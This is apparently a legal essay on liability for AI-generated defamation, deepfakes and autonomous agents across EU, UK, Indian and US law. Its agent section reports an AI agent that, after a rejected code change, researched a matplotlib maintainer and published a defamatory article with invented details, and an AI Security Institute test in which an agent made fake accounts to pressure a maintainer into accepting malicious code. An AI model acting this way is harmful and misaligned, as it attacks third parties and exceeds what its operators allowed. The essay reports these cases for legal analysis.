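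*Russmedia* could matter a great deal to people whom users imitate with AI. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025), law professor Lorna Woods treats it as a case about using someone's image without consent. A fake nude of Tarrant in an advertisement would be data about her sex life even though it was false. The marketplace would have to stop it before anyone saw it, which no takedown procedure can do.

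The duty to check posts before publication covers only the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which includes health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Criminal convictions fall under a separate article, and a cloned lullaby reveals nothing on the list. For those posts Tarrant would rely on the GDPR's ordinary duties, such as accuracy, and *Russmedia* would still help her because it stops the host from relying on its exemption. The ruling adds little when the accusation appears in a chatbot's own window, because the provider had no exemption there in the first place.

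It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond classified advertisements. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) argue that it could affect any platform that makes money by spreading users' posts about identifiable people. This is plausible because most social networks' terms give them a broad license to reuse what people post. A marketplace can hold back an advertisement for an hour while it checks who placed it, but a social network that did the same for every post mentioning somebody's illness or politics would end anonymous discussion of public figures and delay everyone else's posts. Courts would do better to limit the duty to advertisements and sexual images, where consent matters most and a short delay does little harm.

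### The liability directive the Commission dropped

The Digital Services Act mostly determines when a company can't be liable. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to win claims against companies that could be liable.

Suppose a promoter cancels Tarrant's German tour because of a chatbot's false answer that she had been convicted of fraud, and she sues the provider for damages. She has to prove that the provider was negligent and that its negligence caused the answer. The provider might admit that it skipped a test but argue that the model would have produced the same answer anyway. Tarrant can't observe what the model would have produced if the provider had run the test.

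Under the proposal, a court would have presumed the link between the company's fault and the output if she showed three things:

- The company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The breach had probably influenced the output.
- The output had caused her loss.

The company could then have tried to disprove the link. A general chatbot would normally fall outside the AI Act's "high-risk" category. For systems outside that category, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. A separate power to order companies to disclose evidence would have covered only high-risk systems.

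The Commission announced in its work program of February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year. Technology companies had argued that the AI Act and a new law on defective products were enough. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected. His objection was sound for claims like Tarrant's, because the Commission had designed the proposal and the product law as a pair, and only the proposal could have covered damage to a reputation.

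### Software as a defective product

In October 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems, unless it is free, open-source and not supplied commercially. As under American strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Judges can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A major update can count as a new product, so a chatbot launched in 2025 may come under the new rules if its maker substantially changes the model after they take effect.

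| Injury | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner used it for work | Yes |
| Income lost because of a false accusation | No |
| A damaged reputation | No |
| A copied voice | No |

The directive's preamble states that purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Companies can't claim under the directive at all, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it. If the chatbot's software wiped Tarrant's family photographs, she could claim for them, but not for the tour she lost because of its false answer. She could claim for the tour only under national fault-based liability law, without the help the withdrawn directive would have offered.

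Psychological harm is the only category of damage through which these cases might fall under product liability law. A woman who develops clinical depression after strangers generate nude pictures of her could argue that the image generator was defective because it lacked safeguards, even if she wasn't its customer. The manufacturer would answer that the picture, not the software, injured her, and that pictures aren't products because the directive's preamble excludes the content of digital files. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the writer meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. The woman's argument is stronger than the reader's because she is complaining about a missing filter in the software,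 not about advice in a text. Her argument is much less convincing when applied to a false sentence about Tarrant, where the words themselves did the harm.

### Britain's plan for chatbots

Britain still has the hosting exemption it inherited from the EU's rules of 2000, and it regulates platforms separately through the Online Safety Act. In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced that it would apply that Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, which would close the gap that kept Ofcom from investigating the standalone Grok service. The government sought power in its Crime and Policing Bill to make the change by regulations. It also proposed a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images shared without consent.

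The chatbot plan would make providers assess how their systems might produce illegal material and take proportionate steps to prevent it. This would suit sexual deepfakes like those Grok produced, but it would do little to protect reputations, because illegal content in the Act means content that amounts to a criminal offence, and England abolished criminal libel in 2010. Sending a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause serious distress, can be a crime, but a chatbot doesn't know or intend anything.

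Section 192 of the Act already addresses that problem for bots. When a service decides whether a bot-generated post is illegal, it must consider the state of mind of the person it may assume controls the bot. That helps when a fraudster runs a thousand fake accounts. But when a provider's own model falsely states that someone has a criminal conviction, the person in control is a company whose staff have never seen the statement, so Tarrant's problem of finding someone who knew remains.

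### India's labels and short deadlines

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective February 20. The amendments cover audio, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that people are likely to take them for a real person or event. Ordinary editing, such as correcting colors, is exempt. Services that let people make such material must label it prominently, embed information about its origin where technically feasible, and prevent certain illegal uses. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the image, but the final rules dropped the fixed size.

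India's removal deadlines are much shorter than those in Europe or America. A host has three hours, down from 36, to obey a court order or government notice to remove illegal material. When someone complains about a nude or sexual image of themselves or an electronic impersonation, the host has two hours, down from 24. A host that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for users' posts.

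| Situation | EU | UK | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user posts a fake nude of Tarrant | The host must act promptly once it knows | The host must prevent it where proportionate and remove it quickly | The host must act within two hours of her complaint |
| A user posts her cloned voice | Depends on national law, such as Denmark's proposal | Usually outside the Online Safety Act unless it is part of a crime such as fraud | Needs a label; two hours if it impersonates her |
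| A chatbot falsely tells one user that she is a convicted fraudster | No exemption; national defamation law applies | Outside the planned extension unless it is a crime | Outside the synthetic content rules, which don't cover text |

A two-hour limit is likely to produce more removals that nobody has reviewed. Suppose a platform receives 2,400 such complaints a day, half of them during a four-hour evening peak, and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. A 48-hour limit would require 17 reviewers on duty around the clock, while a two-hour limit would require 34 during the peak. Automatic removal costs far less. Removal without review may be acceptable for a nude picture, but it is harder to justify for an alleged impersonation, because a comedian's imitation of a minister can look or sound like one.

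India's rules impose duties on generators as intermediaries, but the country's Information Technology Act generally protects an intermediary only if it does not select or modify the information it transmits. A generator composes the information, so it may have an intermediary's duties without ever qualifying for the protection. This is consistent with the purposes of the two rules, though providers will object to it. The duties apply because a generator can prevent harm at the source, while the protection is for services that merely carry what other people supply.

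## Autonomous agents and operators who cannot be identified

India's rules, like Europe's, depend on finding a business to regulate. But anyone can download a model, run it on a rented computer under an invented name and let it post online for days without supervision. If such a program accuses Dora Tarrant of fraud, no company is presenting the accusation as its own answer, and the person who started the program may never have read it.

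### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent, submitted a code change. AI tools had flooded the volunteers with poor submissions, so they accepted new code only if a human who understood it was involved. Shambaugh rejected the change.

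In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reports that the agent then looked up his past contributions and personal details and published an article of about 1,100 words about him on its own website. The article called him prejudiced and insecure, accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom" and included invented details. Shambaugh published a reply on February 12. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article.

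The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the report and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized. Shambaugh knew who was responsible for the quotations, but not who was responsible for the agent's article.

The Decoder reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and act on a schedule. The operator said the agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work, and that they answered most of its questions with short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterward. The agent used models from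 several companies in turn, so no company could see everything it did.

A plain-English settings file defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but contained no tricks for evading a model's safeguards. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, so the operator may not have written all of it.

According to GitHub's records, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published it without instructions, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human did everything and pretended to be an AI. These are only his estimates, and nobody can check the operator's story. A victim deciding whether to sue would be just as uncertain.

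The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that, during tests that July, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code (AISI 2026). The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no real-world harm.

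### Getting the post removed

Shambaugh had no copyright claim over an article that only criticized him. GitHub hosted the agent's website, and Section 230 let it leave the article up. GitHub could still act under its terms of service, which require a human to accept responsibility for every automated account.

Removal can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account so that a public record would survive. Someone who plans to sue should ask the host to preserve its login records before asking it to take anything down. Removal may not last, since an agent can open another account and post a reworded article within minutes.

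### Finding the operator

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena, an order requiring a company to hand over what it knows about the account. Judges hesitate to grant these subpoenas because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The leading case is *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which a town councilman in Delaware wanted to identify a blogger who had accused him of "mental deterioration". The state's Supreme Court required him to try to notify the blogger and to produce evidence for every element of his claim within his control. He didn't have to show actual malice, since he couldn't know the state of mind of someone he hadn't identified. He still lost, because the court thought no reasonable reader would take the posts as fact.

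Other courts also weigh the plaintiff's need against the poster's right to anonymity, a test from a New Jersey case called *Dendrite*. The Digital Media Law Project records a 2009 Tennessee case in which the parties argued over that test and the judge refused to block the subpoena. In 2023, John Stafford, an Ohio jeweler, sued the unknown people behind two Facebook pages. His subpoena to Meta failed, and he later named six people as defendants, according to Dayton Daily News' *‘Complete fabrication’*. A victim without the records has to guess whom to sue, and a wrong guess harms someone who wasn't responsible.

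Shambaugh would have trouble meeting the *Cahill* standard, because a claim that he felt threatened reads as opinion. He would have to rely on the invented details and show that they were false and damaging.

Judges should apply the usual test for unmasking an anonymous author even when the victim says an AI agent wrote the article. The victim could argue that an operator who neither wrote nor read the article deserves less protection, because that person isn't exercising a right to speak anonymously. But the judge can't yet know who wrote it, and if calling the author a bot were enough to get a name, a politician could unmask any critic that way.

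Copyright owners have an easier way to identify an anonymous operator. Under section 512(h) of the copyright statute, an owner can get a subpoena from a court clerk without suing anyone. The owner files a takedown notice and swears to use the name only to protect the copyright. Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Review* (2026) reports that a Maryland judge refused to quash such a subpoena to the domain registrar GoDaddy, and calls it another way around the protections for anonymous speech. In 2022, however, a California judge quashed a subpoena to Twitter over photographs in posts criticizing a billionaire, because the posts' use of them was probably fair. Appeals courts have also held that owners can't use the procedure against internet access providers that merely transmit data.

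Even a valid subpoena often leads only to another company.

| Company | What it may know | Why the search may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The host of the post | An email address and the internet addresses of logins | The operator used a throwaway email and an anonymity network such as Tor |
| The email or internet provider | A subscriber's name | It has deleted its old logs, or the login came from a rented server |
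| The company that rented out the server | Payment details | The operator paid in cryptocurrency, or the company is abroad |
| The company that runs the model | Payment details and the agent's requests | The operator downloaded the model, so no such company exists |

If a victim needs records from three of these companies in turn, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding something usable, the search succeeds about a third of the time. Many states also allow only one year to sue for defamation, and naming a John Doe defendant doesn't always stop that period from running.

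### Suing the operator

If the operator is found, they would probably argue that Shambaugh is a public figure, who must prove actual malice, because he took part in a public argument over AI-written code. But the Supreme Court held in 1979 that defendants can't turn somebody into a public figure by attacking them, and few people had heard of Shambaugh before the article. As a private figure, he would need to prove only negligence.

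The operator's own account is good evidence of negligence, because a careful person wouldn't give a program a public blog, tell it not to back down and then tell it to stop asking what to do. The operator could answer that nobody had seen an agent do this before. That was a fair point in February 2026, but it gets weaker with every similar incident.

Leaving the article online may be a separate ground for liability. In 1952 a California court held that a tavern owner could be liable for defamatory graffiti on the men's room wall if he knew about it and didn't remove it within a reasonable time. An operator who learns what an agent has posted and can delete it is in much the same position. Here too, ignoring a public figure's evidence could amount to actual malice.

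The operator might invoke Section 230, which protects users of online services as well as the services themselves, and argue that the company behind the model supplied the words. The company would answer that the operator's settings shaped them. Since the operator also supplied the blog and let the agent publish on it, a judge should hesitate to treat the article as entirely someone else's.

A plaintiff who wins may still spend more on hourly legal fees than he recovers, since a hobbyist with a rented server may not be able to pay damages. Shambaugh believes he limited the harm to his reputation by replying quickly, but less harm would also mean a smaller award.

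### What the model's developer owes

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, a 2025 commentary, imagines an AI sales agent that defames another business, and asks whether anyone is to blame if the user isn't and developers can't be sued. Under current law, developers probably have few legal duties to strangers. A company that releases a downloadable model doesn't publish what the model writes on somebody else's computer, just as a printing press manufacturer doesn't publish a libelous newspaper. The victim could allege careless design, but American judges are reluctant to hold a company liable for what an independent person does with its product.

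Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues that negligence law is well suited to companies that develop and release foundation models (large models that other products build on) because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits of a risky activity. Under negligence, the developer's duty could depend on how much control it keeps. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block some requests and close the operator's account, so it can act when a victim writes to it. A company that has released its model's weights can't do either, so its responsibility would have to rest on how it tested the model before release.

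Shambaugh believes ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked on their websites. If so, a claimant could argue that a provider should apply similar safeguards to agents. It would be harder to show that the safeguards would have stopped this article, since the request might have been only for a reply to unfair treatment.

Free software licenses usually disclaim all liability. The disclaimer protects the developer against claims by the operator, who accepted the license, but Shambaugh never agreed to it.

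### Rules that supply a responsible person

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts stop looking for a state of mind in AI cases and, where a law requires one, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design, maintain and use the program would owe reasonable care, even where human speakers would be liable only if they acted knowingly or recklessly. A company couldn't lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

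They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind in speech cases because people who fear liability for honest mistakes will censor themselves. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't become afraid to speak. They also address the interests of people who want to read what a program writes, noting that courts don't excuse a speaker who knowingly defames a public figure just because an audience wants to hear the statement.

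That reply covers deliberate lies but not honest mistakes, and it is the person running the program who fears liability. Suppose a volunteer uses an agent to summarize town council meetings. If one careless error about the mayor could lead to a judgment against the volunteer, they may switch the agent off, and the town loses its summaries. The proposal is stronger for automated posts that nobody has asked to read. But it would add little for private claimants, and only the Supreme Court could relax the rule for public figures.

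Their comparison with human agents has also drawn criticism. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under the common law, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects to a "duck test" under which software becomes a legal agent because it behaves like one. Claimants may not want software to count as an agent, because an employer is generally liable only for what employees do as part of their work. An operator could argue that the agent was acting outside its job when it attacked Shambaugh, an argument that makes no sense if the software is a tool. Ayres and Balkin themselves call AI programs technologies that people use, and the people remain responsible.

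Other scholars look for intent in what the people around a system did. The law firm Jones Walker summarizes an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, so a machine's autonomy needn't end the inquiry into intent. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing blame when a system acts independently but isn't a legal person. Either approach could help in a case against an operator who wrote "Don't stand down", but neither would identify that operator.

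California has passed a narrower rule, AB 316. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar defense over its chatbot. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. Rathbun's operator therefore couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own, but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to attack anyone. The statute also doesn't change the elements of defamation, including actual malice.

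The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That would help most when the operator is anonymous or has no money, because a developer is usually easy to find. The victim would still have to know which model wrote the post. The Rathbun agent switched between several models, and only the operator and the companies that ran them might have records of which one it was using. The word "unintended" could also let a developer avoid liability by arguing that the operator ordered the attack, which an unidentified operator can't confirm or deny. Congress could prevent this by making the developer prove that a person gave the order.

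Developers of downloadable models reasonably object to a rule that would make them pay for any harm a copy does, since a stranger may have altered that copy. Under such a rule, many would stop releasing their weights, and researchers and small businesses would lose the use of them. A fairer rule would make developers liable only for behavior that the unaltered model also shows.

### Why a label seldom leads to a person

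Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents and trace them to their owners. Lawmakers have mostly passed rules on labeling instead.

| Rule | What it covers | What the hidden mark reveals |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | That a machine generated or altered the material |
| China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025 | Synthetic text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | The service's name or code and a reference number |
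| California's AI Transparency Act | Images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and an identifier for the file |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2026. It requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, though generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Drafts of the accompanying voluntary code of practice combined metadata with an invisible watermark, because a screenshot erases metadata and heavy editing can damage a watermark. People who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, as well as certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The Act exempts people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes, which might cover a hobbyist like Rathbun's operator.

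California's statute deliberately avoids identifying the user. Providers must offer a free tool that reads the marks, but the tool can't display personal information about whoever made the file. Otherwise, anyone could check who had generated an embarrassing picture. A claimant with a subpoena might still use the file's identifier to find an account, if the provider kept a record linking the two. The law doesn't cover text, so it would not have applied to the article about Shambaugh.

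A label on synthetic media is more likely to lead to a person in China because separate rules there require synthetic media services to verify their users' real identities. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels, and if a service provides a file without a visible label at a user's request, it must keep records for at least six months. The drawback is that the state can trace someone who makes a satirical cartoon as easily as someone who makes a fake nude.

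Downloadable models weaken all three systems. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, its software added an invisible watermark, but users could turn it off by deleting a line of code. Text is even harder to mark, since a second model can reword it. Labels would therefore stay on honest users' content but not on content made to defame someone.

Labels can still help. A reader who knows that a machine wrote an accusation may check it, and a victim can tell from a marked file which provider to contact. But MJ Rathbun's account already identified itself as an AI agent, and that didn't tell anyone who ran it.

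A more useful rule would require hosts to verify who is responsible for each account that posts automatically, and to release the name only under a test like the one in *Cahill*. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that actuaries would quickly identify and discipline anyone whose agents wrote for their magazine or took their exams. Actuaries have a professional body with a list of members, but anyone with an email address can contribute to open-source software.

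South Korea's experience shows the risk of verifying everyone. From 2007 it required large websites to check the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's sites, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year. Limiting identity checks to automated accounts would put less data at risk, but hosts would first have to detect the agents that pretend to be human.

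### Making the agent a legal person

Lawmakers could also make the agent itself legally responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) explains that courts would first have to adapt existing concepts, for example by asking what a "reasonable robot" would do. It also warns that law-abiding agents could still cause harm together through huge numbers of individually harmless decisions. For example, if 500 agents each posted one unkind opinion about Shambaugh, he might have no claim against any of them.

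An agent without money can't pay damages, so the more practical proposals attach it to a company. Delaware's plan for firms that run autonomously would give a claimant a registered name and an address for legal papers. If the state also required insurance, the claimant could collect damages. But registration won't help against operators who want to stay hidden, because they won't register.

The company form could even leave victims worse off. A company's owners normally don't pay its debts, so if Tarrant won $200,000 against a registered agent with $3,000 in its account, she might collect only the $3,000. Today she could pursue the operator's own savings, if she could find them. Any state that creates such companies should require enough insurance to cover the harm an agent can do, and keep the people who set one up liable for their own carelessness.

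Some states have instead banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and natural features such as rivers, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also ban AI personhood, stop AI systems from running companies, and hold owners and users responsible for the harm their systems cause. Such bans are useful because they stop operators from shifting liability onto an AI system with no assets. They wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because nobody claimed that MJ Rathbun was a legal person, and he still didn't know who owned it.
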